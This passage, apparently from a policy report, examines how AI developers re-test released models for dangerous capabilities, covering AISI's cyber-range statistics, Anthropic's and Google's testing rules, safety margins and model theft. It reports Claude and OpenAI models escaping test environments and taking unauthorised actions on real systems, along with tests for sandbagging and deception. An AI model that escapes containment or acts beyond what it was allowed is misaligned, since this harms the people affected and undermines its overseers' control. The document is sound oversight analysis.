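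Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI reported that this checkpoint had finished the attack in six of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received it, so people outside the company were using it. The weights had changed, so this was not strictly a post-release gain, but anyone comparing two rounds of a re-test has to interpret counts like these.

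A model that finishes only some of its attempts can succeed twice as often in one set of ten as in another without having improved, just as a fair coin sometimes gives three heads in ten tosses and sometimes six. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, shows how easily luck could produce such a gap.

There were nine successes in 20 attempts. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good, so that any nine of the 20 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts out of 20. In 62,120 of them, one checkpoint has at least three more successes than the other. So:

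p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference established. Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to tell whether the checkpoints were equally good. If AISI had run 30 attempts with each and seen the same proportions, nine successes and then 18, the figure would have been about 4%.

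Other results point towards a real improvement. The April version did not complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, while the newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. This is also weak evidence, with p at about 0.21 if the April version also had ten attempts. Still, results improved in both simulations, and AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do. That conclusion is reasonable given all the evidence, but the count of three against six is not enough to support it alone.

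Evaluators learn more from the same runs if they also count the steps completed in each one, as AISI does. A run that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 5 are both failures, but the first is evidence of much greater capability.

Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less data. One complete run in April was enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out an attack of this kind, so a developer whose threshold was "can finish The Last Ones" would have known then that the model had met it. A developer that saw no successes could conclude less. A model with a 26% chance of finishing each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a success rate of about one in four, which would be enough for an attacker who can retry without being caught.

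Even ten successes out of ten on The Last Ones would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The test has no defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

### What testing costs

A thorough re-test takes a lot of work and computing. Describing its experience in 2024, Anthropic wrote that trials with human participants needed a good expert baseline, enough participants and careful statistics. Automated tasks needed some of the most engineering because somebody had to build a realistic virtual environment. Staff also had to isolate vulnerable machines, block harmful outputs and, if a task used the open internet, review by hand what the model did with its tools. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use up to a billion tokens, and the 30 attempts that might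 settle whether a checkpoint had improved could use three billion.

Re-testing at short intervals makes all of this harder, and a rushed test may miss the gain in capability it is meant to find. Anthropic later lengthened its three-month interval partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

A test can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models should have had no internet connection, but an outside organisation had misconfigured its test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series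 of unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate AISI test, in which the model had deliberately been given internet access.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, but outside testing of unreleased models stayed paused for several weeks, Reuters reported. Anthropic announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. During the pause, outside testers could not have told Anthropic whether an unreleased model had become better at hacking.

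Dangerous-capability tests are themselves risky, partly because of the features that make them informative. Testers switch off a model's filters to see what it can do, and they give it hard problems that reward persistence and unusual solutions. They also run the tests many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to turn up. Re-testing a released model carries the same risk because testers run a version without the filters that ordinary customers get. Tests with only written questions are much less risky because the model has no tools to affect anything outside the test.

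Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do several things:

- cut the test environment off from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision
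- confirm that each task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere
- state in the prompt which systems the model may and may not touch
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has added a hacking task with no permitted solution to see what a model does when it gets stuck.

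These precautions also make the new results harder to compare with the old ones. A prompt that lists forbidden systems may make a model more hesitant. A monitor may end a run that would have succeeded, and a model without internet access can't look anything up. If a released model scored 40% on a cyber test in June and 35% under the new rules in September, its ability might have stayed the same or risen. To find out, the developer would need to run some of the old tasks under the new rules with the June prompts and scaffold, though it can no longer safely reproduce every condition of the original test.

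## The three-month rule and what replaced it

A developer has to choose the trigger for re-testing a model, meaning the event, date or measured change that makes a new test due. Anthropic has substantially changed its triggers twice since 2023. It first doubled the time between tests, then replaced the date for testing with a date for publishing a report.

### Calendar, compute and event triggers

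A calendar trigger makes a test due after a fixed time, such as three months. Nobody has to notice a change in the model first, and if the developer publishes its test dates, anyone can check whether it kept to them. But because the dates are fixed, the developer may spend a month testing a model that nobody has improved, or find out in March about a gain that outsiders made in January.

A compute trigger requires a test after a measured amount of growth, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute. This suits models in training, because a developer that trains faster also has to test sooner, but it hardly helps with a finished model.

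An event trigger makes a test due when something specific happens, such as the developer replacing a checkpoint, starting to sell fine-tuning or discovering a serious case of misuse. OpenAI's biology tests in August 2026 fit this description, since they accompanied new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. An event trigger can tie a test much more closely to the cause of a gain than a date can, but it works only for events the developer knows about. A developer knows when it opens its own fine-tuning service, but it may never hear about a scaffold that a stranger posts online, or may not realise how much the scaffold helps.

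The imaginary model Heron illustrates how much the choice of testing rule matters. Testing every three months found the crossing in month six. A test triggered by the new fine-tuning service would have come in month five, when the better prompts and the free scaffold were already available, and might have found the crossing a month earlier. Testing every six months would also have found it in month six, but only by luck. If Heron had crossed the threshold in month seven, the three-month rule would have found the crossing in month nine and the six-month rule in month twelve.

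### The 2023 promise

The first version of Anthropic's policy required a test after every fourfold increase in compute, including in the middle of training, and also "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so within a few months. But a developer could adopt the general framework without the three-month interval.

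The wording did not specify which models Anthropic had to test. The sentence begins "During model training and fine-tuning", and according to an introductory note, the commitments mainly concern future, more powerful versions of Claude. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic said what it would do if it discovered that it had under-elicited a model already in use, which suggests it expected to keep testing such models. In May 2024 it described the practice as re-testing its most capable model. Anthropic therefore most likely promised to re-test only its most capable model every three months, not every model on sale.

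It was also unclear how to count the three months. If a round of tests takes several weeks, the interval could run from one start to the next or from one finish to the next. The difference matters because the interval is only about 13 weeks.

In 2023, Anthropic expected that it might have to test more often. For more dangerous models, it suggested testing after every doubling of effective compute instead of every fourfold rise, or leaving a larger safety margin for improvements made after training. A little over a year later, it lengthened the three-month interval between tests.

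### Three days late

When Anthropic replaced the policy on 15 October 2024, it published a review of how well it had kept to the old one. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its most recent tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It said its teams had used the extra time to improve the tests by refining their elicitation. The new policy would specify how to measure the interval and lengthen it to six months, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

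Anthropic gave a broader reason in the new policy's list of changes. It said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

A delay of three days is trivial, and Anthropic judged that it had posed minimal risk. The reason for the longer interval is more important and at least plausible. A thorough round of testing takes a lot of work, and a team that has to start the next round soon after the last has little time to improve its methods.

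But time pressure doesn't explain all the weaknesses that Anthropic admitted in the same review. For instance, a team could add the missing chain-of-thought prompting in much less than three months. Anthropic said it had begun to track such gaps systematically, which would have helped however long the interval between tests.

Anthropic could also have kept a short check every three months and added a thorough assessment every six months. The 2023 policy already allowed testers to start with an easy test and go on to harder ones only if the model did well. The new policy divided testing into a short check and a full assessment, but it set no date for the short check on a released model.

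Anthropic published little about the three-month rounds. Its first policy was in force for almost 13 months, long enough for four complete intervals. For past assessments, its policy page directed readers to overviews for two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The page did not give a dated list of the rounds, and when Anthropic disclosed the late round, it gave neither the model's name nor its scores. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic was working to the schedule. Anthropic had also promised its board quarterly reports on how it was carrying out the policy, including any failures, so it may have a fuller internal record.

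### Six months, measured from the last model tested

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment of new and existing models, "as needed". This checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, the full procedure described earlier. A model met that standard in either of two ways:

- it performed better on automated tests in risky subjects by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute
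- six months' worth of better fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time, such as after an unexpected event. Otherwise, a model below the standard needed no further testing. Because Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month after a model met the standard, about seven months could pass between decisions.

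The rule for hacking was looser because Anthropic had not set a capability threshold for it. The company promised to keep assessing the risk and to test models either before or after release. It hoped to publish an update about every six months.

Comparing each model with the last one tested can, oddly, exempt older models from re-testing. Suppose that Heron passes in January and its developer fully assesses a stronger successor, Osprey, in May. By July, Heron has had six months of improvements but is no more capable than Osprey, the last model tested. On the most natural reading of the rule, Heron doesn't need a new test. If the developer releases and tests a stronger model every few months, Heron may never need one.

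This is reasonable as long as Osprey passes. If a stronger model stays below the threshold when testers use the newest methods, a weaker one very probably would too. But if Osprey crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer use its result to infer that Heron is below it. Osprey then gets stronger safeguards, while Heron stays on sale with the lighter ones based on a test from January.

Anthropic reached this position in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, so it applied them, but it kept the lighter ones for Claude Sonnet 4, which it had tested in the same period. From then on, Anthropic could show that Sonnet 4 was still below the threshold only by testing Sonnet 4 itself, or another model at least as capable that also stayed below it. Tests of Opus 4 and its stronger successors no longer served this purpose.

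The 2024 policy did not ensure that outsiders would hear about such a re-test. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it released a model, and expected to post other updates at least every six to twelve months, but the policy set no date for publishing a re-test of an old model between releases. Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025, and its lists of changes for those revisions don't mention the six-month testing interval.

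### From tests to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. It explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and used biology as the example. Its models now did well on most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

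This is a serious difficulty for any fixed testing interval. A developer would learn little from repeating saturated tests every three months, and it can't repeat a long laboratory trial that often, or perhaps even every six months. But Anthropic did not give this as its reason for ending the six-month rule, and it offered no separate reason for that change in its announcement. Its other arguments for the rewrite were about slow government action and safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

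Under the new rule, Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the reports cover all publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. This is broader than the old practice of re-testing the most capable model.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of discovering that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (an AI system acting on goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. Anthropic does not define "significantly" numerically, whereas the 2024 policy defined "notably" as a fourfold rise.

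The main changes are:

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Triggers | Interval | Coverage of released models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Calendar and compute | Three months between tests | Unclear in the text; later described as the most capable model |
| October 2024 | Calendar, compute and the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement | Six months between full assessments | Existing models "as needed" |
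| July 2026 | Calendar and event | Three to six months between reports | All of them, but with no date for new tests |

### Why a report is not a re-test

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must document its capability tests and their results for every model covered. The policy does not require the results to be new. It also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it gives a justification.

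Under these rules, Heron's developer could meet its deadline without running any new tests on Heron. In its sixth-month report, it could repeat Heron's score from before release, point out that newer models were stronger, describe the filters and conclude that the risk was low. The free scaffold from the fourth month would not require an earlier analysis either, because the event triggers cover new releases and internal models, not old models with new tools.

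A careful developer would test Heron anyway. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and gives capability tests as one way to do so. But it decides which older models to test again, and when.

The July 2026 revision also lets a report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to produce thorough reports without adding recent changes at short notice, an argument similar to the one it made in 2024 for the longer interval. With this allowance, the public might not learn of a gain that appears the day after one report's cut-off date until the next report, about seven months later.

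Risk Reports can also reveal problems that a capability test would miss, because they cover safeguards as well as models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats one disclosure in the August 2026 report as more serious than the findings that got most of the press coverage. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A re-test could not have found this, since testers normally remove the filters first.

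### The February and August reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy in February 2026. Sonnet 4 is the report's most interesting model for re-testing because it was the most capable model still under the lighter safeguards and had been in use for about nine months. A gain in capability after release could have mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for a stronger model with better protection.

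Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) compares Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's strongest model, on several biology tests. In one, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The uplift was the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 as the sign that a model needed stronger safeguards.

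Many of the results in the comparison come from other models:

| Test | Result shown for Opus 4.6 | Result shown for Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon-planning trial | 2.53 times the score without Claude (from Opus 4) | 1.70 times the score without Claude |
| First long virology task | 0.89 (from Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (from Haiku 4.5) |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 | 0.397 (from Sonnet 3.7) |

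Anthropic used another model's result when it had not run a test on a given model, or when the other model had scored higher. This is a cautious way to estimate the greatest risk from a group of models, because it tends to make Sonnet 4 look more capable than it was. It is much less useful for finding out whether Sonnet 4 had changed. For that, a reader would need two results for the same model, with dates and a description of the elicitation. Anthropic gives at most one result per test and no dates, so the Sonnet 4 results could be from a re-test or from pre-release tests.

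Anthropic explained that it now reserves the expensive planning trial for models below the frontier, where it needs more evidence to choose between the lighter and stronger safeguards. That is sensible, and the same reasoning would support repeating the trial on Sonnet 4 as methods improved.

The report does contain new tests of two variants of released models: a helpful-only version of Claude Opus, and Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. Anthropic put both through automated conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage or cooperation with misuse. It found no clear sign that the Opus version was deliberately underperforming in tests. Claude Gov cooperated with misuse more often than the ordinary model, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended, but showed little or no change in deception or sabotage.

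These tests measured behaviour rather than dangerous capability. Anthropic expected the evidence on capability to be much the same as for the original models, because it had only lightly fine-tuned the variants. That is a reasonable inference about light fine-tuning, but it does not measure what new tools or prompts might have added since release.

Even for the newest model, Anthropic's conclusion did not follow directly from a test score. Anthropic would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6 on one set of AI research tasks, but it scored just above that, at 0.613. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do such a researcher's job, partly because none of 16 technical staff surveyed thought it could replace one, even with three months of work on its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that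 the survey was small and its questions poorly framed, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The report met both deadlines, coming out just under six months after the first and exactly 30 days after the cut-off date. It did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after 15 July.

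Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This was the best-known change in the August report, and it came from what models had done during those incidents rather than from re-testing an old model.

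The report also has new scores for how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi (2026), lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. These scores compare three models and do not show whether any one of them improved over time. To show that, Anthropic would need to publish earlier and later scores for Mythos Preview on the same tasks. Its next Risk Report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

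## How far below the threshold a model must be to last until the next test

The second premise in the argument for re-testing is that a released model can cross a threshold before its developer would have tested it again. A simple formula shows when that happens.

### The safety margin and the rate of gain

Call the safety margin m. It is the factor by which a model's effective compute would have to grow for the model to reach the threshold. If a model with six times Heron's effective compute would only just reach it, Heron's margin is 6. Let g be the factor by which post-release gains multiply Heron's effective compute each month, so that a g of 1.1 is worth 10% more compute every month. After T months the gains have multiplied it by g to the power T, and Heron is still below the threshold only if:

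gᵀ < m

Suppose m is 6 and g is 1.35 (both numbers are invented). After three months the gains come to 1.35³, or about 2.5, and Heron is still well below the threshold. After six months they come to 1.35⁶, or about 6.1, which is slightly more than the margin of 6, so Heron crosses the threshold about a day before its six-month test.

Doubling the interval from three months to six squares the margin a model needs, from g³ to g⁶. T also has to include the time a developer takes to run the test and decide what to do. If that takes a month, Heron needs a margin of 3.3 under a three-month rule and 8.2 under a six-month rule.

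The formula multiplies gains together, but gains can overlap. On ARC-AGI-3, extra reasoning time added almost nothing to GPT-6 Astra's score once the model had better memory. When gains overlap, a model stays below the threshold longer than the formula predicts.

### Why METR's doubling times are not g

METR's trend in task length cannot be used as g. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and calculates how quickly this length doubles. Each point on the trend is a different model, usually with its own pretraining, so Osprey may do tasks twice as long as Heron could even if Heron itself has not improved at all. The units also differ, since a doubling in task length need not correspond to a doubling in effective compute.

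To measure g, a developer would have to test the same weights repeatedly with the best methods available at each date. METR's experiment with GPT-4 was closer to this, because METR improved the tools around a single version of the model. But it measured what one team achieved, not how fast everyone's methods improved over several months.

In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024. It attributed a factor of 4.2 to larger training runs, 2.8 to more efficient algorithms, and 3 to improvements made after training. Anthropic called the last figure an informal estimate. It has the same weakness as METR's trend, because it describes the whole frontier and includes methods that developers had already built into their newer models.

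Still, it helps to put the invented case in proportion. Tripling every year means a g of about 1.10. A g of 1.35 comes to about 37-fold a year, so Heron was improving as fast as Anthropic thought the entire frontier was, larger training runs included. That is probably much too fast for steady gains in one released model. The two rates give very different answers to how long a margin lasts:

| Safety margin | Gains of 3 times a year | Gains of 1.35 times a month |
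| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 | 19.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 20 | 32.7 months | 10.0 months |

At the slower rate, a model needs a margin of only 1.3 to last three months and 1.7 to last six, so the choice between the two intervals would matter only for models with margins in between. If gains always came gradually, premise 2 would be true of models that had barely passed and false of most others.

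### When the gain comes all at once

Suppose somebody publishes a technique in February that is worth a tenfold increase in effective compute on the dangerous task. It would use up Heron's margin of 6 that day, whether the next test is due in March or June. To absorb both the technique and three months of gains at the faster rate, Heron would have needed a margin of about 25.

A tenfold jump is plausible, because some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed produced larger gains, though mostly on tests of harmless abilities.

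With a shorter interval, the developer finds out sooner about a crossing of this kind, though the crossing can still happen. If the jump is equally likely on any day, the average wait for the next test is six weeks under a three-month rule and three months under a six-month rule. A developer can avoid this wait by testing as soon as it hears of the technique.

A developer therefore needs event triggers to catch jumps and scheduled tests to catch gradual gains. No single improvement of a few per cent would prompt anyone to order a test, but a year of them might use up a small margin.

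### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The margin of 6 has a precedent in the sixfold "safety buffer" that Anthropic aimed for in its 2023 policy. Anthropic wanted a buffer because a model could exceed a dangerous level during training before anyone had finished testing it. Testing a partly trained model takes effort, and a serious test can take a long time because it probably requires fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore chose to design tests that a model would trigger while still somewhat below the level that worried the company.

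The figure of six came from the fourfold increase in effective compute that Anthropic allowed between tests. A model that only just avoids triggering the test has a margin of slightly over 6. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves a margin of about 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Training can continue while the new test runs, as long as effective compute grows by no more than another 50%. If the result is bad, Anthropic pauses training with the model still below the real threshold.

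Most of the buffer was therefore meant to cover growth during training. In May 2024, Anthropic described testing models before release once they had four times the compute of the last model tested. Under that description, a model with 3.9 times the compute could be released without a new test, and in the worst case its margin would be about 1.5. At Heron's hypothetical rate of gain, that margin would last about six weeks. The three-month re-test was the only scheduled check on such a model.

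Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually let it keep a model on sale even if it later found that the model had been under-elicited, because a model that triggers an early test should still be below the dangerous level. This works only if the buffer is still there when the developer discovers the mistake, and the hidden ability that makes a model trigger the test late may have used up some of it.

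It was also hard to tell whether a test left a sixfold buffer in effective compute. In its test of autonomous ability, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because somebody could probably improve such a model easily to succeed much more often. A model triggered the test by passing half the tasks. Anthropic chose half to create the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting that choice to a factor of six.

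Researchers would need a model with about six times the effective compute to check the connection, and a developer is trying not to build that model before its safeguards are ready. Researchers could instead extrapolate from smaller models if the dangerous ability grows smoothly. In 2024 Anthropic hoped that it would, but also reported that each new generation of models had abilities unusually hard to anticipate.

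Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It wrote in its list of changes that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently "the precise buffer we should require", though a precise figure remained a goal. It had also found that new research could make a specific testing method outdated.

This was a fair admission about the evidence, but a developer still needs a margin even if it can't measure it. The same revision lengthened the interval between tests, which squared the margin needed for post-release gains. The company published no figure for the margin, so outsiders could not check whether it had allowed for this increase.

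### "Absent surprising advances"

Anthropic replaced the number with the forecast that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible methods. It excluded methods that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The headroom it left in case the model was stolen also covered customers who modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products.

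The testers had to judge that expected gains would not use up the margin before the next round. They did not have to show that it would survive a tenfold jump if such a jump would be surprising, so Heron could pass in January and cross the threshold in February without anyone having broken the rule. Anthropic did not define "surprising" either, and a run of unexpected improvements in one year should change what testers expect in the next.

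The standard was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic had the burden of proof. Models with very small margins should therefore have received the stronger safeguards anyway, which leaves sudden jumps in capability as the main danger for the rest. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training of a model just below the threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase. The officer could order an early re-test of a released model, but Anthropic set no rule that shortened the six-month interval for models with smaller margins.

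The allowance for theft is harder to justify. A developer can re-test its own copy and add safeguards when the margin runs low, so the margin only has to last until the next test. The developer can't do this with a stolen copy. Gains may level off, but if they continue at a steady rate, they will eventually use up any margin. Even at the slower rate in the table, a margin of 6 would delay the danger by less than 20 months. Extra margin only gives society time to prepare for what the stolen copy will be able to do.

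### Google's early-warning tests

Google designed the tests in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, around the interval between them. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning evaluations" for each dangerous level. A model "passes" these by succeeding at the worrying tasks, so passing is the bad result.

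Google wanted to be confident that a model would pass these tests before it came within a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the dangerous level. A model that fails today should then still be below that level when the next test is due. For models in training, this leaves less room than Anthropic's scheme did, because Google's testing interval and its margin were both a sixfold increase in compute. The design therefore didn't guarantee any extra room for growth while the test was running.

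Google's approach has an advantage for released models because testers can think directly in months and avoid the difficult step of converting a better prompt or fine-tuning method into training compute. But they still need to predict what three months of other people's work will add. Anthropic gave up its own figure because of this forecast, and Google did not explain how testers would become confident in it.

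Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google sets them using test results, expert judgement and other information. The framework fixes no number for either the interval between assessments or the margin. If progress is so fast that the margin no longer looks adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert. This is sensible because nobody can predict how fast models will improve, and the developer can correct its estimate as evidence arrives.

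The weakness is that Google sets no date for the next assessment. It carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model, and again for a later version if that version has improved enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. Adding a new outside scaffold to an unchanged model does not trigger another assessment. Google does promise to monitor its models after release, but without a set date, nobody can say how many months the alert has to cover.

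### Three months or six

The best argument for a three-month interval is that testers don't need to know g as precisely. With a margin of 6, a model can gain up to 82% a month and still be below the threshold after three months, but only about 35% a month if the next test is six months away. Testers also have to forecast only three months ahead, and they find out about a jump sooner.

A hurried test, however, may give the wrong margin. If the testers overlook a technique that doubles Heron's effective compute, a measured margin of 6 is really a margin of 3. Anthropic lengthened its interval to avoid rushed tests. By the formula, waiting three more months shrinks the margin by a factor of g³. If gains triple every year, that factor is about 1.3, so the longer interval is safer against gradual gains whenever it lets testers find at least a third more capability. At Heron's faster rate, they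 would have to find about two and a half times as much.

This is a strong case for six months, and on the evidence about gradual gains it is the better of the two. But it depends on teams using the extra time to improve their tests, and Anthropic gave no figure for how much more capability its longer tests found. Even a perfect test also cannot account for techniques that people invent afterwards. A six-month interval is therefore reasonable only if the developer also watches for new techniques and runs a quick test when an important one appears.

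### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A developer could also write down why it believes a model is safe, and reopen the question when one of the reasons stops being true. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can assess, that a developer has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Google requires one before it releases a model that has reached a dangerous level. The argument may rest on how well the safeguards work, how widely Google offers the model, what other companies' public models can already do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Google's risk assessment may also cover later improvements in the model's capabilities.

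Any of these can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose Heron's developer argues that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and that a novice could not follow the few answers that get through. A new jailbreak would undermine the first claim, and a free scaffold that checks laboratory plans would undermine the second. If the argument is written down, the developer can see which claim has failed and what it needs to test again.

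Google says it may update its safety cases after release based on monitoring and reported incidents, but this statement sets no deadline. It sends important changes to the internal body that approves releases. Incidents are also late evidence, because somebody has already tried to cause harm by the time a developer learns of one. Anthropic's 2025 rules for models that needed stronger safeguards were more definite. They required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

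Google requires these safety cases only for models that have already reached a dangerous level. A model below that level has no safety case to update, even though gains made after its release may be reducing its margin. Anthropic's 2025 policy did require a written argument for models below its thresholds, in a Capability Report, but the report described evidence from around the time of testing. A more useful report would include the assumption the margin depends on, such as "no public technique gives more than a threefold gain on these tasks", and name the person who must order a new test when that assumption fails.

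## What counts as model theft

Once somebody has stolen a model, its developer can't add safeguards to the stolen copy or withdraw it. But people also call it "theft" when the developer keeps much more control, such as when a rival trains its own model on the developer's model's answers, or a stranger uses the model through a contractor's account.

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without authorisation. It does not include using a model that stays on the developer's machines, taking design documents, or collecting the model's answers.

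| What happened | What the taker obtains | Do the safeguards survive? | Can the owner cut off access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight theft | A complete copy of the model | Filters don't; trained refusals last until the taker removes them | No |
| Leak by someone with lawful access | The same, possibly for everyone | As for weight theft | No |
| Partial recovery through the public interface | Some of the weights, too few to run the model | There is no working model to protect | It can block further requests, but can't recover what the taker has |
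| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Probably not | It can close accounts, but can't recall the answers or the new model |
| Unauthorised use | Answers from the running model | Yes, if they apply to the entry point used | Yes, once it finds out |
| Theft of training secrets | Knowledge of how to build or train models | There is no model to protect | No |

RAND's (2024) report on securing model weights uses a broader definition that covers "theft, copying, or mimicry". It counts partial recovery and distillation as ways to steal weights, because either might give the taker something that works like the original. The broader definition makes sense for a security team, which has to guard against all of these. The narrower one is more useful to a developer that has just had a bad test result, because it covers only cases in which the tested model itself is running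 outside the developer's control.

### Lost copies

The best-known losses of weights are leaks. RAND cites press reports that Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. It says at least one was an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

A case like LLaMA counts as a leak if the company gave the weights for research to the person who first posted them, since he was allowed to have them but not to pass them on. It counts as theft if he got them by breaking into the company's network. In both cases, everyone who downloaded the files afterwards got the same weights.

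Whether the copy is public or secret matters more. After a public leak, the developer knows that the weights are out and can warn others. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. If a thief keeps the copy secret, the developer may keep guarding the original for years without knowing that someone else has a copy.

Leaks aside, no leading laboratory had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. The security gaps the Financial Times reported at OpenAI and Anthropic make a secret theft plausible, but nobody has published evidence of one.

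### Fragments of a model

Each answer a model gives carries a little information about its weights, so in theory somebody could work out the weights from enough answers. RAND reports that researchers recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. An embedding matrix is a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary.

These were real weights from commercial models, and the researchers got them without breaking into anything. But the embedding matrix is a small part of a large model. In a model with 100,000 tokens and 10,000 numbers for each, it would contain a billion weights. If the model had 500 billion weights in all, the researchers would have 0.2% of them and could not run the model.

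Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought it would be very easy for an attacker to recover a whole model in this way, while others thought it obviously infeasible. RAND also left open whether a portion of the weights would be of any use to an attacker.

### Copying abilities through answers

Distillation means sending a model many prompts and training another model on its answers, which doesn't require recovering the weights. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They also let outsiders do it to build products that don't compete with theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Developers object when competitors do it without permission.

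In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning, at grading other answers, and at finding replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors.
- Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of tools and computers.
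- MiniMax had over 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of tools.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. This is one company's account of its competitors, and Anthropic also used it to argue for chip export controls it already supported. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's data without permission. That is a fair objection to the companies' moral complaint, but it doesn't change how dangerous a distilled model is.

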